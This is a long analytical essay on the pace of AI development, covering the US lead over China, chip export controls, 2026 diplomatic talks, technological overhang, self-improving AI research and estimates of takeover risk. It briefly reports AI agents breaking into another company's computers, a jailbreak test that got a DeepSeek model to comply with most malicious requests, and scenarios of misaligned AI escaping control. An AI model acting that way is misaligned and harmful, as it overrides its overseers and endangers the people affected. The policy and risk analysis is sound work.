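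In Jones's model, waiting does not reduce the risk from AI. An extension by Houlden (2024) adds safety progress during a pause and growth from sources other than AI. Both additions strengthen the case for patience, since people would keep getting richer during the pause and face a smaller risk when it ended. But neither would help those who died in the meantime, so a planner who expects AI to lengthen lives, and not only raise incomes, still has an extra reason to hurry.

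## How far ahead the United States is, and whether China would slow down

The rivalry with China justifies speeding up only if doing so would widen America's lead, and it rules out slowing down only if China would keep going anyway. Both conditions depend on how far behind China is, how much of its progress comes from American companies, and what its government wants from AI.

### Months and chips

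The most direct way to measure the lead is to count the months between an American model and the first Chinese model to match it. Anthropic was referring to this gap when it estimated the lead at several months or more. The AI Futures Project, the forecasters whose worked example Gan used, estimate four to eight months. They think China would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

The lead looks longer when measured in chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated in 2025 that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. He also quoted projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Anthropic cites a comparison of the American chipmaker Nvidia with its Chinese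 counterpart Huawei.

| Measure | American lead | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of the best models | 4 to 8 months | Models that companies keep to themselves |
| Total computing power, 2025 | 10 to 1 | How well each side uses its chips |
| Computing power added in 2026, without smuggling | 31 to 1 | Chips that each side already had |
| Computing power added in 2026, with smuggling at its usual rate | 10 to 1 | Chips that each side already had |
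| Nvidia's output compared with Huawei's, 2026 | 25 to 1 | Other chipmakers, and American chips that reach China |

A simple formula makes months and chips comparable. If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth *m* months, an advantage of *C* times is worth

*m* × log₁₀(*C*).

Using Alexander's range of 12 to 24 months for *m*, we would expect a six-month lead if America had only two or three times as much computing power as China. America's actual advantage is larger, so something must make up for most of China's shortage. Alexander thinks new methods from one country soon spread to the other. Anthropic blames copying and the use of restricted chips. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, which leaves fewer for building the next model.

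Comparisons of models can understate or overstate the American lead. Anthropic gave Mythos to only a few organizations in April, so comparisons of public models would have underestimated the lead. A Chinese model that learned from an American model's answers may do better on familiar tests than on new kinds of work, which would also hide some of the lead. The gap between open and closed models, however, may exaggerate how far behind China is. Chinese companies used to release many of their best models openly, but Anthropic reports that they now seem to be keeping them proprietary.

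These figures don't measure how well each country uses AI. Alexander thinks China is most likely to get ahead in applications, because it already outdoes America in most advanced manufacturing and can push AI into factories, schools and weapons despite objections. A six-month lead in models is the lead that matters to someone worried about the first superintelligence, but it does little to reassure someone worried about drones and factories.

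### How much American progress China inherits

The AI Futures Project's two figures give a rough idea of how much of China's speed comes from following the leader. If China is six months behind and keeping pace, it would reach the leader's current level in six months. If it would need a year to get there with nobody ahead of it, then about half its present speed comes from following.

On that assumption, if American companies reached every future milestone six months sooner, Chinese companies would reach it about three months sooner, and the lead would grow by only three months. The lead would grow by two months if it is now four months, and by four if it is now eight. In each case, the world would have six months less to prepare.

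The same applies to slowing down. An American slowdown of six months would eventually delay China by about three, so the American lead would shrink by about three months rather than six. A short pause might shrink the lead by proportionally more at first, because Chinese developers could keep learning from models that American companies had already released.

American progress reaches China in several ways, and speed affects each of them differently:

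- *Copying outputs.* A better American model gives better answers to train on, so progress passes to the follower. Anthropic cites an article in a state-owned Chinese outlet that called this practice the "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend. Chinese developers also use American models as research tools. They can do neither with a model that a company uses only internally, so American companies would pass on less progress if they released less.
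- *Stealing model weights.* The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who gets them gets its full ability at once. Faster progress makes the weights more valuable to steal. Only better security protects the lead here.
- *Computing power.* Progress in American AI does not give China more chips. It may widen the gap, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and use more AI in their research.
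- *Energy.* Anthropic lists abundant, cheap energy among China's strengths. Faster progress in American AI does nothing to reduce that advantage, but it is worth less while China lacks the chips to use the power. If China solves its chip shortage, it may be able to expand its data centers faster than the United States.

Hastening AI progress therefore widens the US lead most when its companies keep their models secure and use them mainly for their own research. But this secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice danger, and the companies would give up sales that pay for the next model.

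### Chip controls in practice

Government policy can change how many chips China has much faster than American companies can extend their lead. When Alexander wrote in 2025, the US government was debating whether to let Nvidia sell more advanced chips to China. The Institute for Progress calculated that large sales could reduce America's advantage in new computing power from between 10 and 30 times as much as China to about twice as much.

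The government has since allowed some sales, but China has bought little. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under license was still the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. He described a "paucity of orders," attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips, and guessed that those chips were many years behind. Bessent has an interest in making the policy look successful, but if orders are in fact few, legal sales have not brought about the 2-to-1 scenario.

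Chinese companies have other ways to get computing power. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. For years, companies could rent chips this way because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that its rules did not cover computing as a service.

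That changed on 19 November 2026, when a new rule on remote access took effect. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license if they know that covered chips will go to a data center that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centers, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting work between them. The limit also applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes.

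According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, far fewer than companies use to train a leading model. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, because the government sees a high risk that the chips will go elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying American companies in those five countries.

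Nobody yet knows how well the rule will work. Data centers have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and those customers may hide it. The legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. In January the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the loophole, but by May the Senate had not passed it.

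If the controls do work, they might even delay dangerous AI, since Chinese competition would put less pressure on American companies.

### What safety rules cost the American lead

Opponents of AI regulation often say that it would let China win. Alexander tried to estimate how much of its lead the United States would lose because of regulation. He considered laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic dangers and report what they find.

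He put the direct cost of testing at about $25 million per company. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add a thousandth at most. People at AI companies told him that extra staff, complexity and delay would matter more, and suggested a total of 1 percent. He allowed another 1 percent for the measures safety advocates were likely to ask for next, mainly outside audits and a way to check where chips are. If training costs 2 percent more, a tenfold advantage in computing power falls to about 9.8 times.

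The formula for converting computing power into time turns this into days, and allows a comparison with larger costs and with chip sales:

| Change | Computing advantage | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety rules add 2% to training costs** | 10 falls to 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| **Safety rules add 10%** | 10 falls to 9.1 | 2 weeks to a month |
| **Safety rules double training costs** | 10 falls to 5 | 4 to 7 months |
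| **Chip sales give China half of America's total** | 10 falls to 2 | 8 to 17 months |

The last row assumes that sales continue long enough to change each country's total computing power as well as its yearly additions. But Alexander's main point holds even if his figures are far off. Someone who fears a Chinese lead should care far more about chips than about the safety laws of 2025.

Alexander's estimate treats safety as an expense, so it doesn't apply to limits on speed. If a law makes every American company wait six weeks before training a model, the wait can shorten the lead by up to six weeks, however many chips the companies have. Six weeks is roughly ten times the loss he calculated for the 2025 laws. Alexander accepts that stronger rules could someday slow American AI substantially, perhaps in the 2030s, when China may have solved its chip shortage. Amodei was already asking for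 limits on speed by late 2026.

Some safety measures could also lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased model weights, and better protection stops Chinese spies as well as rogue AI. Governments could use location tags on chips to monitor a pause, and the tags would also make smuggling harder. Alexander adds that light rules might prevent an accident that would frighten the public into demanding much heavier ones.

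### What Beijing seems to want

Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow." The plan is to spend about ten years catching up in chips, stay no more than a year or two behind in models in the meantime, and get ahead by using AI widely. He thinks a government that expected superintelligence soon would not accept being two years behind, since robots and drones would count for little against a superintelligence. He infers that China's leaders don't expect it soon, though he names Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, as an exception. Alexander relies mostly on private conversations, so his account is weak evidence about what China's leaders think.

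China's official policy is broadly consistent with this view. Anthropic, which is much more worried about China, reports that Beijing's "AI+" initiative prioritizes using AI throughout the economy and the state. The small number of H200 orders also supports this view, since a government that expected superintelligence within two years would presumably want every good chip it could get, even if that hurt its own chipmakers.

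Chinese companies seem more impatient. An executive at a large cloud company said supplying restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact, and dismissed the idea that imports would hold back China's own industry. Companies that train flagship models in foreign data centers are trying to reach the frontier, whether or not their government has told them to.

The Chinese state also has ambitions that don't depend on superintelligence. Anthropic says China has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that military strategists hope AI will help its armed forces surpass America's. This supports Anthropic's fear of a continuing contest for advantage much more than it supports Aschenbrenner's picture of a rival racing for total dominance.

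China's leaders could change their minds if superintelligence looked close or the American lead started to look threatening. One argument for selling chips to China is that a very large American lead might alarm its leaders into making chip production their top priority. Alexander finds this argument too clever, and guesses that chip production is now about their fifth priority.

Chinese leaders describe the danger of AI in language that American safety advocates would recognize. President Xi Jinping calls on both countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report. Anthropic says growing numbers of people in China's laboratories and policy community are concerned about these risks.

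Their concern has had limited effect on what companies do. In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a DeepSeek model with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These results concern misuse, so they don't show how Chinese companies would handle an AI they might lose control of. But they make it harder to assume that a Chinese company in the lead would be as careful as the more careful American ones.

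### The talks of 2026

China and the United States began to discuss these dangers in their trade talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and that the talks did not cover chip controls. China's Commerce Ministry called the exchange on AI in that month's trade talks the first of its kind, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

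Days later, Xi and President Donald Trump met in Washington and agreed to a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and to a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would be reported or what a warning would contain.

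In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that for such a channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and assign technical staff. One likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's within the United States.

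Bessent set out larger aims on 10 November in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), where he says he expects the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. According to Bessent, they agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included it.

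Trump also said that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But he has promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" AI. The new chip rule took effect the day they met, over Beijing's objections. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes a Taiwanese scholar who thinks Xi wanted to "keep dragging things out and keep talking." The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

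Nothing the governments have announced limits how fast either country develops AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Anthropic likewise expects talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. But a country that is far behind may see an agreement as a way to keep it behind.

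### What an agreement would have to check

The military understanding would be very hard to verify, because an inspector can't easily tell whether a person really made a decision or only approved what a machine recommended. A limit on training is easier to check, since it concerns chips and electricity. Inspectors would still have to establish:

- *Where the chips are.* This includes chips made in China, which American export records don't cover.
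- *What they are doing.* The same data center can serve customers one day and train a more capable model the next.
- *How much work is going on in total.* A developer could divide one large project among many sites.
- *Whether the limit is still low enough.* Better methods let developers do more with the same chips.

The American remote-access rule already addresses some of these questions. It counts the combined computing power of linked data centers and requires suppliers to keep records of who owns their customers. The United States can enforce the rule by withholding chips, but this wouldn't work against data centers that use Chinese chips, so inspecting those would require Beijing's consent.

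A calculation with invented numbers shows why small violations may matter less than large ones, at least for a few years. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips three months to train. A secret site with 10,000 chips would need 30 months, which gives inspectors or informants a long time to discover it. But if better methods cut the computing power needed by two-thirds in the first year, a secret site that waited until then to start could finish in another ten months. An agreement would therefore have to lower its limit over time, or also restrict research on better methods, which would be much harder to monitor.

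Katzke and Futerman think verification could work, as do the people who drafted the treaty against superintelligence. Bostrom is open to inspections during a limited pause. The campaign group Pause AI, in a passage Alexander quotes, argues that China should want a treaty guaranteeing that other nations will stop too.

Even with technical checks on compliance, the United States and China would still have to agree on what to stop doing. If both froze their work where it stood, the United States would keep its lead. If they instead banned models above a certain level of ability, China could keep working until it reached that level, and might catch up within about a year, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate. The United States therefore has reason to prefer the freeze, while China has reason to prefer the ban. A government that mainly wants to use AI in its factories might accept either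 one more easily, because it could keep using the models it had.

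## Whether faster progress now means slower progress later

After a pause in AI development, capability might jump as developers caught up on what they had missed. The case for hastening progress now relies on the reverse effect, that faster progress now slows progress later. Christiano guesses that each year gained now would slow later progress by half a year. The history of other technologies and the growth of AI since 2023 provide some evidence, but the size of the effect depends mostly on how far AI can improve through better methods alone.

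### Pauses in other technologies

If catch-up jumps are common, other technologies should provide examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a 2023 search for them by Heninger, a researcher there. He looked for a steady trend, then a pause caused by something external, such as a war or a ban, then rapid growth back to the old trend because some important input had kept improving during the pause. He checked several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries on the cost and production of technologies and from 21 case studies of technological progress.

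The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war moved industry to more urgent work, and didn't really resume until 1963. In between, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and two years of very fast progress followed. The record still did not quite reach the old trend before progress paused again.

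The graphs for optical cables and particle accelerators look more like overhang, but nobody had held these technologies back. Engineers had reached the limits of one design and needed time to invent the next. Heninger also considered Prohibition, because production methods improved elsewhere while the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. He couldn't find usable figures on costs, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

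In the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a reader proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as an example. The treaties restricted new battleships while aircraft kept improving, and by the reader's count American aircraft carrier strength grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger found gross errors in the available tonnage data, which seemed to show a jump for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. The United States would also have built many ships for its war with Japan even if there had been no treaty.

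These results are weaker evidence against overhang than one would expect from several hundred graphs, because very few technologies seem to have gone through a pause imposed from outside while a crucial input kept improving. The land speed record met those conditions, and progress jumped. AI may meet them too, since computing would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

Heninger's reasons for expecting little overhang in AI are more useful than the count. Fast cars made up almost none of the demand for jet engines, so engines improved without them, whereas AI is a major market for advanced chips. Governments also rarely lift a ban completely. Scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. The rules have loosened since but are still tighter than before 1974. He therefore thought AI progress would more likely resume at a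 similar or slower rate than leap ahead.

This evidence is about delays, but advocates of early spending need to know what happens after a leap forward. In a preliminary, unpublished analysis, researchers at the same group checked whether a head start fades or lasts. In their data, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later percentage rate of growth. If AI is similar, speeding it up by a year now would leave it a year ahead, and later progress would not slow to give that time back. But the dataset was small and probably incomplete, the researchers did no rigorous statistics, and they looked mostly at technologies that were growing exponentially. A technology about to run short of chips or money might behave differently.

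### The record since 2023

Companies have spent enormous sums on AI since 2023, so those years are a partial test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast AI inputs have grown. The computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. There is little public data on training runs since 2024, so outsiders can't be sure that training compute is still growing that fast.

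AI models have kept getting more capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons are still growing exponentially on some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues caution that both measures have flaws.

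A tenfold increase in computing power adds about 15 points to the index, and a method that needs a tenth of the computing power for the same result should add about as much. If the computing power used in training grows 4.5-fold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, the index rises by about 17 points a year. If training runs stopped growing but methods kept improving at that rate, the rise would slow to about 7 points a year.

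Continued rapid progress neither refutes nor confirms the smoothing argument. The slowdown is expected only when companies can't raise their spending much further, and they are still raising it. Nobody can observe how fast AI would now be improving if they had spent less. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* adds that AI research can become self-reinforcing before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that rapid progress can also happen without such feedback. Better evidence will come when computing power grows more slowly. If progress then fell toward 7 points a year, that would support the smoothing argument, while if it didn't slow, better methods would have made up for the shortfall in computing power.

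There is already one sign of the latter, since METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably explains most of the company's recent speed-up.

### Better methods on the same chips

Early spending slows the final stage of AI progress only if some input, usually thought to be chips, stays scarce. An AI that can do AI research might get around the shortage by finding better ways to use the chips companies already own, and each improvement would make it a better researcher.

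Ajeya Cotra describes two views of how quickly AI will advance once it automates AI research in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI. On the fast view, fully automated AI research produces vastly superhuman AI within months, before factories or laboratories have changed much. On the slow view, getting there takes years, because machines must also take over the physical work behind AI, such as making chips. She adds that people who expect a slow takeoff should probably also expect to wait longer for automated science. This makes the hoped-for combination of short timelines and a slow takeoff less likely, because the obstacles that would slow progress after human-level AI would also delay its arrival.

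Better methods can drive growth by themselves only if each gain in research ability brings more progress than it takes to find the next gain. Cunningham and colleagues express this as

*a* × *b* × *c* > 1,

where all three factors are proportional responses:

- *a* is how much methods improve when research effort grows, after allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find.
- *b* is how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable.
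- *c* is how much more capable AI becomes when methods improve.

If the product is below 1, progress in methods slows as the easy ideas run out, unless companies add people or chips. At exactly 1, progress is steady. Above 1, it speeds up even if companies add neither, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

Earlier studies, including one by Eth and Davidson for Forethought in 2025, estimated that growth would not accelerate without some additional feedback, because better methods do not make the next ones easy enough to find. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on how much AI contributes to research.

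AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts this process. In the model, AI first automates coding, then automates the judgment that researchers use to choose experiments, and then improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The forecasters now expect coding to be fully automated three to five years later than in their previous model, largely because they expect AI to speed up research less before that point. This delay doesn't by itself make progress after that point slower. Some of the model's numbers come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

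### How strong the feedback is

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the condition holds. They assumed that methods and research effort both triple each year, so *a* is 1. From the relationship between computing power and the Epoch index, they put *c* at about 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 if *b* is above 1/6.5, so one more point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

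Current AI seems to fall short of that. In a survey for the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 index points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit, that is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so the real gain per point should be lower.

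But 9 percent is an average, and the effect has probably grown. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, it would be about 19 percent a point, enough to pass the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite put the improvement in methods anywhere from 2.5-fold a year for initial training at the largest scale to tenfold for the whole process. Putting these into their formula changes the result a great deal. The last row uses an invented figure for research effort:

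| Methods improve each year | Research effort grows each year | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 32% |

If methods improve tenfold a year, the 9 percent from the engineers' survey is already enough. The last row matters because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that greatly increased total research effort and methods did not improve faster to match, each unit of effort is achieving less than the estimate assumes, and the threshold is higher.

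Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't strong enough yet but appears to be getting stronger. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview beat human researchers at choosing what to do next 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the 2025 Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating more and more of its development to AI, but that full self-improvement has not happened and is not inevitable.

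An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose that training a model has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI learns to do one of them with almost none. Training then takes about half as much computing power as before, and improves no further until somebody speeds up the other step. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI that does research to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that several prominent researchers have so far seen AI find only the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit. AI may also get much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at other work.

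Two of the economists behind the September estimate reviewed such obstacles in a note published by METR (2026). They did not find overwhelming evidence for any obstacle and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How early spending could make takeoff faster

If better methods drive progress during takeoff, heavy early spending might even make that progress faster. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes a model in which capability depends on spending, the quality of chips and the efficiency of methods, and takeoff begins at a fixed level of capability. In that model, a developer that spends more can reach this level with less efficient methods, which leaves more improvements for AI researchers to find after takeoff begins.

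For example, suppose takeoff begins when the combined gains from budgets, chips and methods reach a millionfold. If spending grows slowly, budgets might be ten times larger by then, chips a hundred times better and methods a thousand times better. If it grows quickly, budgets might be a thousand times larger, chips ten times better and methods a hundred times better. Takeoff comes sooner with fast spending, and methods then have ten times as much room left to improve as they would with slow spending.

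Larger training runs also free more chips to run AI researchers once training ends. In the model, a training budget a hundred times as large leaves enough chips to run ten times as many copies of an AI researcher. Their combined output rises only about threefold because the copies partly duplicate one another's work.

The post compares a baseline with a world in which developers exhaust their room to increase spending three times as fast before takeoff. The maximum speed of takeoff more than doubles with the extra copies, but rises by only about a tenth without them. The post stresses that the figures are illustrative and some of the parameters arbitrary, but they show that most of the effect comes from the copies.

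If takeoff is far away, however, early spending works as its advocates hope. Spending would then reach its limit before takeoff anyway, so starting early doesn't affect takeoff's speed and gives people longer to study capable models. The invented example in which early spending stretched takeoff from 4.5 months to five years also left out any improvement in methods.

If the model is right, developers should improve methods early and hold back on giant training runs, and a pause that stopped research on methods but let spending continue would backfire. But better methods also bring takeoff closer, and the model doesn't account for the time lost. One critic objected that the model treats the room for more spending as fixed. That room actually doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips, so using it up early does more good than the model implies.

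Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the smoothing argument more completely in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* They think intelligence may have thresholds beyond which a small improvement has enormous effects. Human intelligence developed gradually from that of our ape ancestors, though quickly by evolutionary standards. Industrial civilization then arose much faster, leaving other animals no time to adapt. So a company could increase its computing power in small, regular steps and still cross a threshold suddenly.

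The comparison shows that gradual causes can have abrupt consequences, but not where a threshold for AI would lie or whether people would see it coming. The other objection doesn't depend on thresholds. Developers grow AIs through training instead of designing them part by part, and nobody knows how to grow one that reliably cares about what its makers intend. Building a series of smarter AIs sooner doesn't in itself teach anyone how to do that. It gives researchers more to study, which helps only if they have time to learn from each system before the next arrives.

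### What could still hold progress back

Better methods may not replace chips as easily as the fast view requires, because researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its research computing power on experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A million AI researchers with good ideas would still have to wait for computing power to test them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion? (2025)* estimates how well extra researchers can substitute for experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

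Some methods also work only at a large scale. Recent research found that methods have improved faster for the largest training runs than for small ones, which suggests that some discoveries pay off only for developers with enough chips to use them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of methods and *T* is the computing power used in training. If *T* is 100, improving *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving it from 100 to a million adds nothing until *T* grows as well. If AI works at all like this, automated research would quickly run into a shortage of chips, and progress would again depend on how fast companies could build data centers.

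That construction could slow if memory chips or power run short, or if companies run out of money because AI doesn't raise economic output fast enough to pay for ever larger projects. Good training data could also become scarce, although AI might help produce more of it.

Christiano's figure, that the world gets back half a year for each year gained, is possible if one of these limits constrains the final stretch of AI progress and developers reached that limit because of early spending. If methods can improve without more chips, the world may get back much less time.

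Public opposition may do more than early spending to keep computing power scarce. Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years. Someone who wants a slow takeoff has reason to welcome this, unless the chips go to data centers elsewhere.

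## How much safety an extra year buys

If faster progress now doesn't slow progress later, hastening AI leaves less time for safety work, and we lose whatever safety that work would have added. Nobody has measured how much that is. An experiment can show that a new training method makes a model deceive its users less often, but not how much a year of such work lowers the chance that AI escapes human control. The figures people use are guesses about different kinds of year.

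### The estimates

The most detailed guess comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. Gan's model of the race uses its 18-month takeoff and its 75 percent chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible AI takeover. The project's forecasters put the US lead over China at about a year. They think the United States could stay ahead and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent if independent assessors estimated the risk each company was running and the government capped it. They offer these numbers "for the sake of example."

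A year therefore seems to be worth 35 percentage points, but a cap on risk would also give companies reason to choose safer, more expensive designs, pay for closer monitoring and withdraw a model that they caught misbehaving. Some of the 35 points come from those measures, which would help even without the extra year.

In a reply to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40 percent. If Anthropic led by three months, which he considered an optimistic case for the company, he thought the chance would still be perhaps 20 percent. With a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, he expected it to be substantially lower, but he doubted that anyone would get such a lead. He doesn't think today's safety methods would work on systems far beyond human ability, which automated research might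 produce quickly. He thinks more time would help because people could first use weaker AI to improve those methods. The 20 percent figure also assumes that a fairly careful company is in front, so the drop from 40 percent can't be attributed to the three-month lead alone.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He wants the United States and China to agree to delay superintelligence until about 2040, so he evidently thinks more than a decade of extra time is worth having.

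The table puts the numerical guesses on one scale. The Greenblatt row is based on reading "substantially lower" as 10 percent, a figure he did not give.

| | What the time consists of | Risk before and after | Share of risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **McAleese** | A year of research before superintelligence | 50% to 49% | 2% |
| **Greenblatt** | Two more years of lead | 20% to 10% | 29% |
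| **Bostrom's main scenarios** | The first year of a pause with the finished system | Any level, cut by 43% | 43% |
| **AI Futures Project** | About a year of limits on risk during takeoff | 75% to 40% | 47% |

McAleese's figure is for research done without access to the dangerous systems, while the other three are for time spent close to them or studying them. That may explain much of the gap. The higher figures are fairly close to one another, but this is weak evidence because they are all guesses.

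### Gan's model of a single laboratory

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out what such guesses imply. This model is a companion to his model of racing laboratories, but it follows a single laboratory through takeoff. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, and it divides that power among three uses:

- *Customers* get 45 percent at full speed.
- *Capability research* gets 50 percent. It produces stronger models, which in turn speed up the research.
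- *Safety research* gets 5 percent. It adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous.

Danger comes both from having a model in use, which is a state risk, and from advancing to a stronger one, which is a step risk. The hazard in any month is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the hazard of using the current model, *k* is the hazard of each unit of capability gained, *v* is the speed at which capability rises, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves both kinds of danger. If the monthly hazards add up to *H* over the whole takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The danger grows steeply with capability, so at full speed three-quarters of it falls in the last three of the 18 months.

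Gan asks whether a government could promise both that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no advance in capability will come more than a year late. The limit on delay is meant to prevent a rival from overtaking.

The ceiling in his example is 0.0492 a month, or nearly a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each month for three companies together. Without safety research, using the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which would bring catastrophe after about eleven days on average. That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. With every chip devoted to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them take about 17 months. The government has 30 months, 18 for a full-speed takeoff and 12 for the permitted delay.

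Seventeen months is a minimum, because a laboratory that puts every chip into safety never builds a stronger model. Gan proposes a plan that combines safety research with development. For the first year, the laboratory does only safety research. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development work that would have taken half of its chips now takes an eighth, leaving seven-eighths for safety research.

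| Plan | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full speed** | Gan's main assumption | 75% | None |
| **Learn for a year, then put all spare chips into safety** | 69% of that | 8% | 13% |
| **The same plan** | Gan's main assumption | 2% | 13% |
| **Learn for 7.5 months, then share spare chips with customers** | Gan's main assumption | 8% | 4.1% |

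The 8 percent in the second row is close to a worst case, since 69 percent is the lowest productivity at which the plan stays under the ceiling. Full speed would be even more dangerous than 75 percent if safety research were that weak. No plan can keep both promises below 57 percent, and Gan can't say whether one can between 57 and 69 percent.

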